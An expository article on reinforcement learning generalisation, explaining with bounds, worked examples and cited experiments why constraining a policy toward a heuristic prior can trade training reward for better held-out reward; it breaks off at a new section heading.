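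Larger policy networks can overfit less than smaller ones. A network does need enough capacity to memorise, and Zhang, Ballas and Pineau had to use a bigger one before it could learn random labels for 10,000 images. But in CoinRun the larger network had the smaller generalisation gap on every training set of more than 100 levels, and larger networks also generalised better across the Procgen games. A learned unmasking policy with only a few hundred thousand parameters may therefore still overfit.

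Noise in the reward widens the gap when it is tied to particular cases. Training reinforces whatever scored well, including what scored well by luck. Luck that changes from one attempt to the next tends to average out over more attempts. But a wrong answer in the training set stays wrong on every pass, so further passes give the policy more chances to learn it. Even so, in Rahman and colleagues' experiments, most models trained with up to 30 per cent of the answers wrong did about as well on new questions as they did when trained on clean data, and Qwen models kept their gains in maths and science with as many as 70 per cent wrong.

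## Why a lower training reward can go with a higher test reward

More training cases narrow the generalisation gap, but they are often scarce or expensive. A constraint can narrow the gap without new cases, at some cost in training reward. The argument that this can be worth the cost has four premises:

1. The best policy in a smaller set cannot earn more training reward than the best policy in a larger set that contains it.
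2. Held-out reward is training reward minus the generalisation gap.
3. The gap grows with the freedom to fit, meaning the range of different policies that training could have produced.
4. There are good policies close to the heuristic.

The relation between held-out reward, training reward and the gap is true by definition. Applying it to a constrained policy $C$ and a freely trained policy $F$, and writing $G$ for the gap, gives

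$$J_{\text{test}}(C) - J_{\text{test}}(F) = \underbrace{[G(F) - G(C)]}_{\text{reduction in the gap}} - \underbrace{[J_{\text{train}}(F) - J_{\text{train}}(C)]}_{\text{cost in training reward}}.$$

The constraint therefore raises test reward when it shrinks the gap between training and test reward by more than it lowers training reward. If there are good policies near the heuristic, it lowers training reward only slightly.

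With a hard restriction, the cost cannot be negative, because the free search could also have chosen any permitted policy. The same is true of a penalty. Let policy 1 be the best under a weak penalty $\beta_1$ and policy 2 the best under a stronger penalty $\beta_2$, with training rewards $r_1$ and $r_2$ and divergences from the prior $k_1$ and $k_2$. Each policy does at least as well as the other under its own penalty:

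$$r_1 - \beta_1 k_1 \ge r_2 - \beta_1 k_2, \qquad r_2 - \beta_2 k_2 \ge r_1 - \beta_2 k_1.$$

Adding these gives $(\beta_2 - \beta_1)(k_1 - k_2) \ge 0$, so policy 1 is at least as far from the prior as policy 2. The left-hand inequality then gives $r_1 - r_2 \ge \beta_1 (k_1 - k_2) \ge 0$. Strengthening the penalty therefore cannot raise training reward, as long as training finds the best policy each time.

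### An example: picking from a list

Reinforcement learning adjusts a policy gradually, but the effect is easier to see if training simply picks the top scorer from a list. Suppose a free search covers 1,000 policies. One of them solves 70 per cent of all questions of the relevant kind, and the other 999 solve 60 per cent. A constrained search covers ten policies near the heuristic, each of which solves 66 per cent. Both searches score every policy on the training questions and keep the one with the highest score, and the policies' errors are independent. (Strictly, the free search should include the ten as well, but that would change the results by little more than a point.)

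With 100 training questions, the score of a 60 per cent policy has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{0.6 \times 0.4 / 100}$, or 4.9 percentage points. The highest-scoring of 999 such policies typically scores about 76 per cent, which is 3.2 standard deviations above its true rate. The 70 per cent policy usually scores near 70 per cent, so it has the top score only about one time in eight, and the policy that the free search picks solves about 61 per cent of new questions on average. The highest-scoring of ten policies scores only about 1.5 standard deviations above its true rate. The best score in the constrained search is therefore about 73 per cent, and the chosen policy solves 66 per cent of new questions.

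| Training questions | Search | Best training score | Success on new questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | Free | 0.76 | 0.61 |
| 100 | Constrained, neighbours at 0.66 | 0.73 | 0.66 |
| 100 | Constrained, neighbours at 0.55 | 0.63 | 0.55 |
| 1,000 | Free | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| 1,000 | Constrained, neighbours at 0.66 | 0.68 | 0.66 |
| 1,000 | Constrained, neighbours at 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.55 |

With 100 training questions, the constraint lowers training reward by three points but narrows the gap between training and test reward by eight, from 0.15 to 0.07, so reward on new questions rises by five points. With 1,000 questions, the standard deviation falls to 1.5 points, and the highest training reward that any of the 60 per cent policies gets by chance is only about 0.65. The free search then nearly always finds the best policy, and the constraint lowers reward on new questions by four points. The two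 searches do equally well on new questions when there are roughly 300 training questions.

If the heuristic's neighbours solve only 55 per cent, the constraint does harm with either number of questions. At 100 questions it still shrinks the gap by seven points, but it lowers training reward by 13. The constraint can help even when the neighbours are worse than the best policy. At 100 questions they only have to beat the 61 per cent that the free search achieves.

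Assuming independent errors overstates how much a long list of policies raises the chance of a lucky score. Two policies that differ in only a few choices get mostly the same questions right, so their scores rise and fall together, and listing both adds little to that chance. Counting policies also doesn't work for neural networks, which can represent far more policies than anyone could list.

### A floor under held-out reward

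For lists, counting does give a guarantee. Take one policy chosen in advance, with rewards between 0 and 1. By Hoeffding's inequality, the probability that its training reward on $n$ independent cases exceeds its held-out reward by $\epsilon$ or more is at most $e^{-2n\epsilon^2}$. With $M$ policies, the probability that this happens to any of them is at most $M$ times as large. Setting that probability to $\delta$ and solving for $\epsilon$ shows that, with probability at least $1 - \delta$, every policy on the list satisfies

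$$J_{\text{test}} \ge J_{\text{train}} - \sqrt{\frac{\log M + \log(1/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

With 100 questions and $\delta = 0.05$, the deduction is 0.22 for 1,000 policies and 0.16 for ten. In the example, this gives a lower bound on test reward of 0.54 for the free search and 0.57 for the constrained one.

PAC-Bayes theory (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct") replaces the count with a KL divergence, so it also covers neural networks. The designer chooses a distribution $P$ over policies before seeing the training cases. Training produces another distribution $Q$, and the program draws a policy from $Q$ when it acts. Majumdar, Farid and Sonar (2020), in *PAC-Bayes Control*, give the result for robot controllers in terms of cost. In terms of reward, with probability at least $1 - \delta$, every $Q$ satisfies

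$$J_{\text{test}}(Q) \ge J_{\text{train}}(Q) - \sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{KL}(Q \,\|\, P) + \log(2\sqrt{n}/\delta)}{2n}},$$

where $J(Q)$ is the average reward of policies drawn from $Q$. Picking from a list is a special case. If $P$ gives equal weight to $M$ candidates and $Q$ puts all its weight on one, the divergence is exactly $\log M$, as Tang, Chen and He (2026), in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, point out.

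The proof uses an inequality that holds for any function $f$ of a policy:

$$\mathbb{E}_Q[f] \le \mathrm{KL}(Q \,\|\, P) + \log \mathbb{E}_P[e^f].$$

Let $f = 2n\Delta^2$, where $\Delta$ is the policy's generalisation gap. Because the designer fixed $P$ before seeing the cases, large gaps are rare among policies drawn from $P$. For $n \geq 8$, the average of $e^f$ under $P$ exceeds $2\sqrt{n}/\delta$ with probability at most $\delta$. Dividing by $2n$ then bounds the average of $\Delta^2$ under $Q$. The square of an average is never more than the average of the squares, so taking the square root gives the bound. If the designer had chosen $P$ after looking at the training cases, $P$ could give more weight to policies that happened to score well on them, and the proof would fail.

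With 1,000 cases and $\delta = 0.05$, the deduction is 0.078 at a KL divergence of 5 and 0.322 at 200. A policy at divergence 5 with a training reward of 0.80 therefore has a floor of 0.72. A policy at divergence 200 with a training reward of 0.90 has a floor of 0.58, and even a perfect training reward would raise it only to 0.68. With 100,000 cases, the deductions shrink to 0.008 and 0.032, so the policy at divergence 200 has the higher floor, 0.87 against 0.79.

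Maximising the floor is a form of KL-penalised training, and the formula gives the penalty's strength. Near a KL divergence of 5, one more unit of divergence lowers the floor by about 0.0032 with 1,000 cases and by 0.0003 with 100,000. On this theory, the penalty should shrink as data accumulate, roughly in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$.

The $n$ in the formula counts different cases, so repeated attempts at the same prompt don't increase it. Tang and colleagues give a bound that separates the two sources of error, with one term that shrinks only as the number of prompts grows and another that shrinks as the total number of attempts grows. If every attempt takes the same compute, their bound is tightest with one attempt per prompt. GRPO needs more than one because it learns by comparing attempts at the same prompt.

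### Floors for robots and language models

Majumdar and colleagues trained robot controllers to maximise this floor. In one simulation, a wheeled robot used 20 distance readings to drive among cylindrical obstacles. The candidates were 50 versions of a hand-built rule that turns the robot away from nearby obstacles, and $P$ gave them equal weight. With 100 training environments, the guaranteed success rate was 82.2 per cent at 99 per cent confidence, and the actual rate on new environments was about 91.3 per cent. With 10,000 training environments, the guarantee rose to 90.4 per cent but the actual rate only to 91.7 per cent.

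The floor rose by eight points while performance hardly changed, so the floor is a poor predictor of performance. It can also rank policies wrongly. Majumdar and colleagues tried a more flexible controller, with ten adjustable numbers, and centred $P$ on one hand-set version of the rule. With 100 environments, this controller had a lower floor (77.6 per cent) but a slightly higher success rate (92.5 per cent) than the simpler one. In the list example with 1,000 questions, the counting bound gives both searches a floor of about 0.63, although the free search's policy is four points better.

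In another experiment, Majumdar and colleagues trained a neural network, with and without the KL term, to choose where and at what angle a robot arm should grip an object. The hand-built guess was to grip the object at its centre of mass, and they chose $P$ to keep grips near that point. After training on 2,000 objects, the network trained with the KL term had a floor of 70.6 per cent and picked up 82.0 per cent of 1,000 new objects. A network of the same design trained without it picked up 78.0 per cent.

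Majumdar and colleagues attribute the difference to overfitting, but the experiment leaves other explanations open. They do not report how often either network succeeded on the training objects, so it isn't clear that the constraint lowered training reward. The constrained network drew its weights at random while the other's were fixed, and the randomness itself may have helped. Both networks also learned from a target grip for each object, which the researchers found by trying 750 grips, so the training was closer to imitation than to reinforcement learning.

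Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, obtained the first informative floors for a language model with billions of parameters after reinforcement learning. Their prior gives more weight to changes to the model that take fewer bits to describe, and doesn't involve a heuristic. The length of the description takes the place of the KL divergence. They first trained a four-billion-parameter model fairly freely, then trained a much more restricted version to imitate it. The restricted version's changes had a description about 15,000 times shorter, on average, than the first model's.

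Zhu and colleagues did this for maths, programming, general knowledge and database queries. The floors were within 6 to 11 per cent of the restricted model's accuracy and 9 to 51 per cent above the original model's. With a less severe restriction, the same four-billion-parameter model had no useful floor. But the restricted model, despite its better guarantee, was less accurate, keeping only 84 to 97 per cent of the freer model's performance. Each training set had more than 400,000 questions, so there was probably little overfitting for the restriction to prevent.

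In games and robot control, successive steps of an attempt depend on one another, so they do not count as independent cases. Zitouni, Hennequin and colleagues (2026), in *PAC-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Trains Generalizable Policies*, derived a bound for such data. The deduction grows with the square root of the mixing time, which is roughly the number of steps before the starting point stops mattering. Suppose each step earns between 0 and 1 and the discount is 0.99, so the return can reach 100. With 100 attempts, a divergence of 5 and 90 per cent confidence, the deduction is about 2 for a mixing time of 1 and about 20 for a mixing time of 100.

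Zitouni and colleagues built this bound into an algorithm called PB-SAC. It runs soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard method for continuous control, and adjusts the policy every 20,000 steps to raise the bound. PB-SAC did about as well as plain SAC on four simulated movement tasks, and better on a task with long-delayed rewards. But it keeps moving the prior $P$ towards the current policy, so these results are not evidence for a fixed prior. Zitouni and colleagues report that without those moves, the KL term grew so large that it pulled the policy back and hindered learning.

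### When training misses the best policy

A constraint is certain to lower training reward only if training finds the best policy available, and in practice it often doesn't. On maths questions, Zhu and colleagues searched the same small set of restricted models by direct reinforcement learning and by imitating a less restricted model. Imitation gave about 10 per cent more training reward in the same number of steps, so direct reinforcement learning had missed better policies within the set.

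A constraint can raise training reward if it makes the search easier. Hong and colleagues, for example, let the unmasking policy choose only among the five blanks where the model is most confident, which cuts the number of possible orders for a block of 32 blanks from about $2.6 \times 10^{35}$ to at most about $9 \times 10^{20}$. The policy also learns nothing from a GRPO group in which every attempt fails, and a constraint can make such groups rarer. If the policy solves a question 30 per cent of the time, a group of eight attempts has a 94 per cent chance of including at least one success. If the policy has drifted and solves it only 1 per cent of the time, the chance is 8 per cent.

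In *On-Policy and Off-Policy Learning for Large Action Spaces*, Aouali (2026) studied systems, such as recommenders, that choose among very many actions and learn from records of past choices. The thesis found that ease of optimisation can matter more than statistical accuracy. On datasets with up to a million actions, objectives that were easier to optimise consistently beat more sophisticated estimates of reward.

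If the constraint raises training reward by making training more successful, the constrained policy can also get a higher reward on new cases, even if the gap between training and test reward stays the same.

### Two different KL divergences

The divergence in the PAC-Bayes bound is not the one that people penalise in practice. The usual penalty compares the probabilities of actions, or of whole sequences of actions, while the bound compares distributions over policies. Aouali, Brunel and colleagues (2023), in *Exponential Smoothing for Off-Policy Learning*, connect the two by treating a randomised policy as a mixture of deterministic rules $h$:

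$$\pi_Q(a \mid s) = \Pr_{h \sim Q}\,[h(s) = a].$$

If $Q$ is close to $P$, the action probabilities must be close too. The reverse does not hold, because very different mixtures can produce the same action probabilities.

Suppose the heuristic gives two blanks equal probability on each of 1,000 training questions. One learned policy always picks the blank further to the left, while another has memorised a separate choice for each question. On every question, both policies have a per-action divergence from the heuristic of $\log 2$ (about 0.69), so the usual penalty is the same for both.

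In the PAC-Bayes bound, the KL divergence from $P$ depends on what $P$ is a mixture of. If $P$ is an even mixture of "always left" and "always right", the policy "always left" has a KL divergence of $\log 2$. If $P$ tosses a separate coin for each of 1,000 questions, a policy that fixes every answer has a KL divergence of $1{,}000 \log 2$, or about 693. With 1,000 training cases and $\delta = 0.05$, the bound deducts 0.06 from the training reward for the general rule and 0.59 for the memorised choices.

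Keeping the policy's action probabilities close to the heuristic's does limit overfitting in a cruder way, by limiting how much their average rewards can differ. Let $K$ be the average KL divergence from the heuristic over complete attempts on some set of cases. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, Pinsker's inequality implies that the policy's average reward on those cases is within $\sqrt{K/2}$ of the heuristic's. At $K = 0.02$ the limit is 0.10, so a policy that stays this close on new cases cannot do much worse than the heuristic. At $K = 2$ the limit is 1, which is already the largest possible difference, so it guarantees nothing. For a given $K$, adding training cases does not tighten the limit.

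Tang and colleagues include both kinds of distance in their analysis of training from human feedback. The divergence between distributions over policies adds to the error from having a finite number of prompts. The distance between the policy's responses and the reference policy's responses affects the error from the reward model. In their setup, the reward model learns from the reference policy's responses, so its mistakes can have a larger effect as the policy moves away from them. Their theory therefore supports a per-response constraint mainly as protection against a flawed reward model.

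### Small gaps around bad policies

A constraint can shrink the gap and still leave only bad policies to choose from, as with the neighbours at 0.55. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) has a similar result for policies that exploit errors in an automatic answer checker. A KL penalty limits how much more often the policy exploits these errors than the reference policy does, so it guarantees a low rate only if the reference policy's rate is low.

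This can't be detected from the size of the gap. The survey *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (Steier, 2025) explains that when the set of functions a program can learn excludes the right one, the program confidently fits a wrong function. Because the error is systematic, it does not show up as statistical uncertainty.

Aouali and colleagues give an example in which a technique for reducing variance keeps the learner close to a poor policy. There are 100 actions. Action 1 earns 0.100 on average and each later action earns 0.001 less than the one before, so action 50 earns 0.051. The learner has 50,000 records of an old policy that chose action 50 95 per cent of the time and spread the rest evenly over the other actions. The standard way to estimate what a new policy would earn is to weight each recorded reward by how many times more likely the new policy is than the old one to take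 that action. If the new policy always takes action 1, each record of action 1 gets a weight of 1,980.

Such large weights make the estimate very noisy, so people often cap them, here at 100. The cap cuts the estimate for action 1 from 0.100 to about 0.005. Action 50 then looks best, and the program roughly keeps the old policy, even though action 1 would earn nearly twice as much. The estimate for action 50 is accurate, so the gap between estimated and actual reward is close to zero.

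## How a fixed prior reduces variance, and the bias it adds

In the example with 100 actions, capping the large weights made the estimates vary less but kept the program close to a poor policy. Holding a policy close to a fixed heuristic likewise reduces variance but adds bias. For a single numerical decision, a short calculation shows when this raises held-out reward and how much it lowers training reward.

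### Three sources of variance

Gradient noise is the error in a single update, which the program has to estimate from a small batch of attempts. A step in a noisy direction makes the policy itself noisy. For a learning rate $\alpha$, Cheng, Verma and colleagues (2019), in *Control Regularization for Reduced Variance Reinforcement Learning*, write the variance that one update adds to the policy as

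$$\mathrm{Var}[\pi_{k+1}] \approx \alpha^2\, \frac{d\pi_k}{d\theta}\, \mathrm{Var}[\nabla_\theta J]\, \frac{d\pi_k}{d\theta}^{\!\top},$$

so doubling the learning rate quadruples it.

Seed variance is the variation between finished runs that differ only in the random numbers used for the starting weights, the order of the cases and the sampled actions. It can be large, as in *Uncertainty-Gated Exploration Noise Suppresses Task Collapse in Online RL Fine-Tuning* (2026), where three seeds of one robot-training set-up levelled off at scores of 0.32, 0.47 and 0.51. Adjusting the exploration noise during training brought three seeds to between 0.56 and 0.59, so a fixed prior is not the only way to reduce seed variance.

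Sample variance is how much the policy would change if the training cases were a different draw from the same distribution. Of the three, only sample variance bears directly on generalisation. Let $a$ be the action that a trained policy takes in some situation, and $D$ the training set. Then

$$\mathrm{Var}(a) = \underbrace{\mathrm{Var}_D\big(\mathbb{E}[a \mid D]\big)}_{\text{sample variance}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_D\big[\mathrm{Var}(a \mid D)\big]}_{\text{seed variance}}.$$

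Repeating a run with new seeds on the same training set measures only the seed variance.

Gradient noise adds to sample variance when it comes from quirks of the training cases, because these do not average out over repeated passes the way luck in single attempts does. Seeds affect generalisation when several policies earn the same training reward but perform differently on new cases, since the seed may determine which policy training finds. But many bad seeds produce runs that fail to learn, and preventing these failures makes optimisation more reliable without narrowing the generalisation gap.

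### The best weight on a prior

Suppose a bakery bakes the same number of loaves every day, and its reward is minus the squared difference between that number and the day's demand. Demand has a variance of 40. The best number to bake is the long-run average demand $m$, but the bakery has records of only ten days. The number that earns the most reward on those days is their average demand, $X$. This average would vary from one set of ten days to another, with variance $\sigma^2 = 40/10 = 4$. The baker also has a rule of thumb, $P = m + b$, which is always off by $b$ loaves.

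If the bakery gives the rule a weight $w$ and bakes $(1-w)X + wP$, its error is $(1-w)(X-m) + wb$. Because $X - m$ averages to zero, the cross term disappears when we square the error and take the average:

$$\text{average squared error} = (1-w)^2\sigma^2 + w^2b^2.$$

The first part is variance and the second is squared bias. Setting the derivative, $-2(1-w)\sigma^2 + 2wb^2$, to zero gives the best weight:

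$$w^* = \frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma^2 + b^2}.$$

Statisticians call this shrinkage, because the prior shrinks the estimate's distance from a fixed point. If the rule is off by one loaf, the best weight on the rule is 0.8, and the squared error falls from 4 to $0.16 + 0.64 = 0.8$, which is also below the rule's own error of 1. If the rule is off by four loaves, a weight of 0.8 raises the error to $0.16 + 10.24 = 10.4$. The best weight is then 0.2, which lowers the error only to 3.2.

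The rewards below are averages over many possible sets of ten days. The ten-day average has a training reward of −36 rather than −40 because it is fitted to the recorded days.

| What the bakery bakes | Training reward | Held-out reward | Generalisation gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten-day average | −36.0 | −44.0 | 8.0 |
| Blend, w = 0.8, rule off by 1 | −39.2 | −40.8 | 1.6 |
| Blend, w = 0.2, rule off by 4 | −36.8 | −43.2 | 6.4 |
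| Blend, w = 0.8, rule off by 4 | −48.8 | −50.4 | 1.6 |

With the good rule, training reward falls by 3.2 and held-out reward rises by 3.2. The two amounts are always equal at the best weight, $w^*$. Blending lowers training reward by $w^2(\sigma^2 + b^2)$ and narrows the gap between training and held-out reward by $2w\sigma^2$, and at $w^*$ the first amount is exactly half the second. The remaining gap, $2(1-w)\sigma^2$, does not depend on $b$, so it is 1.6 for both the good rule and the bad one.

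A fixed weight helps whenever the squared error is below $\sigma^2$, which works out as

$$w < \frac{2\sigma^2}{\sigma^2 + b^2}, \qquad \text{or equivalently} \qquad b^2 < \frac{2-w}{w}\,\sigma^2.$$

Any positive weight below twice the best one gives a lower error than no prior. At $w = 0.8$, the rule can be off by up to 2.4 loaves and still help. A small enough weight on any fixed rule would help a little, but the largest weight that helps shrinks as data accumulate. With 100 days of records, $\sigma^2$ is 0.4, and the best weight on the rule that is off by one loaf drops to 0.29. Keeping the weight at 0.8 would then give an error of 0.66, compared with 0.4 from the records alone.

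This calculation assumes that the learner's errors average to zero and that reward falls smoothly as the error grows. Both assumptions are reasonable for, say, a steering angle near its best value. They are less reasonable for choosing which blank in a text to fill next, because a small shift in the blanks' scores either changes the choice or has no effect.

The formula also depends on $b$, which nobody knows in advance. With many similar problems, a program can estimate a suitable weight from the data, as the statisticians James and Stein showed. *Shrinking the Variance* (2025) uses this idea to reduce gradient noise in language-model training. The average reward over a few attempts at one question is a noisy baseline, while the average over the whole batch is steadier but wrong for questions that are unusually easy or hard. A blend of the two gave the lowest gradient variance. The blended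 baseline steadies the updates, but it does not hold the policy near any known behaviour.

### Blending a learned controller with a hand-built one

Cheng, Verma and colleagues gave the first full account of this trade-off for a learned policy held to a hand-built controller. At every step, their method (CORE-RL) averages the two actions:

$$u(s) = \frac{1}{1+\lambda}\,u_{\text{learned}}(s) + \frac{\lambda}{1+\lambda}\,u_{\text{prior}}(s).$$

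Their $\lambda$ can be any positive number. The prior's weight in the bakery formula is $w = \lambda/(1+\lambda)$, so $\lambda = 4$ gives a weight of 0.8.

The prior's action does not depend on training noise, so only the learned part of the blended policy contributes variance. The learned part is multiplied by $1/(1+\lambda)$, which multiplies its variance by the square of that number. The blended policy therefore has $1/(1+\lambda)^2$ times the variance that gradient noise would otherwise cause, or 4 per cent of it at $\lambda = 4$.

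For the bias, let $D_{\text{sub}}$ be the distance between the prior and the best policy that policy-gradient training would reach without it. If training converges, the theorem bounds the blended policy's distance from that best policy:

$$D(\pi_{\text{blend}}, \pi_{\text{opt}}) \le \frac{\lambda}{1+\lambda}\,D_{\text{sub}}.$$

Here $D$ is total variation, the largest difference between the probabilities that two policies give to the same set of actions. It is awkward for averaged actions because two controllers that always accelerate at slightly different rates are already at the maximum distance. The proof treats the blend as a mixture of probabilities rather than an average of actions. The corresponding result for averaged actions is simpler. If the learned part is optimal, the blended action lies a fraction $\lambda/(1+\lambda)$ of the way from the optimal action to the prior's.

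The bias can be smaller than this because the learned part is trained as part of the blend and can compensate for the prior. At $\lambda = 4$, it must change its own output by five units to change the blended action by one. Limits on the actions restrict how much it can compensate. If forces must lie between −10 and 10 and the prior chooses 5, the blended force can only be between 2 and 6.

A fixed $\lambda$ ignores how much the learned controller has improved, so Cheng, Verma and colleagues also tried an adaptive version:

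$$\lambda(s_t) = \lambda_{\max}\big(1 - e^{-C|\delta(s_{t-1})|}\big).$$

The temporal-difference error $\delta$ is the difference between the program's prediction of future reward and its prediction one step later, after it has seen the next reward. When the predictions are poor, $\lambda$ rises, which gives more weight to the prior, a hand-built rule that itself stays fixed. With $C|\delta| = 0.1$, $\lambda$ is about 10 per cent of its maximum, and with $C|\delta| = 2$ it is about 86 per cent. A small error shows only that the predictions are consistent with one another, so a program that had memorised its training cases could also have one.

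Cheng, Verma and colleagues tested the method on three control problems, mainly with DDPG, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm for continuous actions:

| Task | Hand-built prior | Runs per setting | Best setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing a pole on a cart | Controller designed from a model with errors of about 60 per cent in mass and length | 6 | λ ≈ 4 |
| Following other cars, using recorded drives | Rule that accelerates or brakes hard to stay midway between the cars in front and behind | 6 | λ ≈ 5 |
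| Driving a simulated racing car | Simple linear controllers for steering, acceleration and braking | 5 | Adaptive λ |

For the cart and pole, a small $\lambda$ gave high variance and poor reward. Increasing $\lambda$ kept reducing the variance, but past $\lambda \approx 4$ it also reduced the reward, because the policy had too little room to improve on the prior. The driving data came from a chain of five cars on an eight-mile stretch of public road, cut into ten-second episodes. The learned controller drove the fourth car and lost reward for using fuel or coming too close to another car. With little weight on the prior it did much worse, which Cheng, Verma and colleagues attribute to searching a large space of policies with few samples. In the racing simulator, the adaptive version clearly beat both the prior and plain DDPG. Two other standard algorithms showed a similar pattern on the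 first two tasks, but neither completed a lap of the racetrack without the prior.

On the cart-and-pole task, training the policy to imitate the prior and then letting it learn without the prior still gave high variance, and less reward than blending the two. So the benefit came from keeping the prior in place, not from a good start. Adding the constraint to the training objective as a penalty also left variance high and reduced reward, even though in theory it has the same optimum as blending. The theorem's variance reduction is therefore not guaranteed for policies that follow a heuristic only through a penalty.

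Cheng, Verma and colleagues point out that the theorem concerns the policy, not its reward. A policy can become less variable and also earn less reward, as happened in the cart-and-pole task at high $\lambda$. The bias bound also assumes that training converges, which it often does not do in practice, so the researchers measured reward directly.

The variance in the theorem comes from gradient noise in one update, while the experiments measured differences between seeds and episodes. Neither involves drawing a new training set. Each policy was tested on the same cart and pole or racetrack it trained on. Moderate constraints raised reward in these training settings, so the results are mainly evidence of more reliable optimisation. The experiments also used only five or six runs per setting. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), comparing averages of five runs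 per task on one set of Atari games made a change with no real effect look beneficial about half the time.

### Shorter planning horizons

Work on planning horizons tests generalisation more directly. A program that discounts later rewards by a factor of $\gamma$ per step has a planning horizon of roughly $1/(1-\gamma)$ steps, or 100 steps at $\gamma = 0.99$ and 10 at $\gamma = 0.9$. Shortening the horizon adds bias because the program ignores distant rewards, but those rewards are also the hardest to predict from limited data.

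In *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy*, Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues (2015) generated random problems with ten states and two actions. For each problem, they used a few samples to estimate where each action leads, then computed the best policy for the estimated model at various discount factors. They scored every policy with a discount factor of 0.99, using the estimated model for training reward and the true model for test reward.

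As the planning discount increased, training reward rose steadily, as it must when the scoring discount is 0.99, but test reward rose and then fell. A shorter horizon therefore lowered training reward and, up to a point, raised test reward. The limited sample must be the cause, because the planner found the exact optimum each time. The best planning discount increased with more data, but in a second experiment with up to 50 short sequences of actions per problem, it still averaged well below 0.99.

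Jiang and colleagues explain this by counting policies. With known rewards and $\gamma = 0$, only the policy that takes the highest immediate reward can be optimal, barring ties. Raising $\gamma$ never removes a policy from the set that could be optimal under some transition probabilities, and near $\gamma = 1$ the set contains at least $|A|^{|S|-2}$ policies, where $|A|$ is the number of actions and $|S|$ the number of states. For ten states and two actions, that is at least 256 of the 1,024 possible policies. With $n$ samples per state and action, and rewards of at most $R_{\max}$, the loss from planning at $\gamma$ instead of knowing the true model is, with probability at least $1 - \delta$, at most

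$$\frac{\gamma_{\text{eval}} - \gamma}{(1-\gamma_{\text{eval}})(1-\gamma)}R_{\max} + \frac{2R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\sqrt{\frac{1}{2n}\log\frac{2|S||A||\Pi_\gamma|}{\delta}},$$

where $\gamma_{\text{eval}}$ is the scoring discount and $\Pi_\gamma$ the set of policies that could be optimal. The first term is the cost of the short horizon, and the second is the cost of the inaccurate model. The bound explains why an intermediate horizon can be best, but it is far too loose to choose one. With $R_{\max} = 1$, 20 samples and 95 per cent confidence, it never falls below 99, when the largest possible loss is 100. Choosing $\gamma$ by cross-validation, which tests each candidate on data left out of the estimate, came close to the best fixed value at every sample size.

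A step in their proof also shows that a shorter horizon amounts to blending with a fixed prior. Let $\hat{T}$ be the estimated transition probabilities and $I$ a model in which the state never changes. Planning at $\gamma$ in $\hat{T}$ gives the same policy as planning at $\gamma_{\text{eval}}$ in the blend

$$(1-w)\hat{T} + wI, \qquad w = \frac{1 - \gamma/\gamma_{\text{eval}}}{1-\gamma}.$$

Reducing the discount from 0.99 to 0.9 is equivalent to giving a weight of 0.91 to the assumption that nothing will change. *Comparison and Unification of Three Regularization Methods in Batch Reinforcement Learning* (2021) similarly treats a lower discount and an explicit Bayesian prior on the transitions as two ways of constraining the transition estimates.

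Many programs estimate the future reward from each state directly, without a model of transitions. Amit, Meir and Ciosek (2020), in *Discount Factor as a Regularizer in Reinforcement Learning*, proved that for a common way of doing this, lowering the discount from $\gamma_{\text{eval}}$ to $\gamma$ is equivalent to keeping it and adding a penalty

$$\frac{\gamma_{\text{eval}} - \gamma}{2\gamma}\,\hat{V}(s)^2$$

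on the estimated value $\hat{V}(s)$, with some rescaling of the rewards and learning rate. The penalty pulls estimates towards zero. It applies once for each visit to a state, so it is weak for states that rarely occur in the data and absent for those that never do. A hand-built controller, by contrast, chooses an action in every state.

In small grid worlds, Amit and colleagues found that a lower discount factor helped most when data were scarce, when the data covered the states evenly, and when the program moved slowly between parts of the grid. They also trained simulated robots for up to 200,000 steps, with 20 seeds per setting. A discount factor of about 0.99 did best at the full 200,000, and lower values were generally better with less training, though results varied widely between tasks.

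The bias a short horizon adds depends on the problem. Lefebvre and Durand (2024), in *On Shallow Planning Under Partial Observability*, separate the loss into bias and variance and show that the bias is small when different actions lead to similar next states. For example, if a shop's recommendation today has no effect on who visits tomorrow, looking further ahead cannot improve it. Their results also suggest that short horizons are more useful when the program has only partial information about the situation, as most real controllers do.

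### A guess in place of the distant future

Lowering the discount treats everything beyond the horizon as worth nothing. The heuristic-guided method of Cheng, Kolobov and Swaminathan replaces that zero with a guess $h(s)$ of the future reward from each state. With a weight $w$ on the guess (they write $\lambda$ for $1-w$), the program solves a new problem with

$$\tilde{r}(s,a) = r(s,a) + w\gamma\,\mathbb{E}[h(s')], \qquad \tilde{\gamma} = (1-w)\gamma,$$

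where $s'$ is the next state. At $w = 1$ the program looks one step ahead and trusts the guess for the rest, and at $w = 0$ it faces the original problem. At $\gamma = 0.99$, a weight of only 0.05 cuts the horizon from 100 steps to about 17.

Their main theorem divides the shortfall in reward exactly:

$$V^* - V^\pi = \text{regret} + \text{bias}.$$

The regret is the loss from solving the new problem imperfectly, and they identify it with the variance of learning. The bias is the loss from solving the new problem instead of the original. A shorter horizon makes the regret easier to reduce with limited experience. The bias is zero if $h$ equals the true best future reward, or differs from it by the same constant everywhere. If $h$ is off by at most $\epsilon$ after allowing for such a constant, the bias is at most

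$$\frac{(1-(1-w)\gamma)^2}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,\epsilon,$$

or about $35\epsilon$ with $\gamma = 0.99$ and $w = 0.05$.

Because constants drop out, a guess can be far too low and still be useful if it ranks the states well. Cheng, Kolobov and Swaminathan give an example with ten states in a row. A small reward lies nearby on the left, while going right yields more reward in the long run but requires a step with a penalty. They took one guess from a policy that moves at random and another from a short-sighted policy that goes left. The random policy collected less reward from the starting state, but its values rose towards the right, as the true values do. With a weight of 0.5, its guess led to the best policy, while the short-sighted policy's guess did not.

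They also tested the method on simulated robots with 30 random seeds. For an arm that had to reach a target and received no partial credit, they wrote the guess by hand, based on the distance to the target. The same algorithm struggled without the guess and learned the task much more slowly. The weight normally fades during training, but for a hopping robot, with a guess learned from stored data, the best schedule kept it at about 0.05 throughout. Reducing it below 0.02 made performance worse. A lasting constraint was better here than one that faded, although the robot was not tested in new conditions.

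### Priors that change during training

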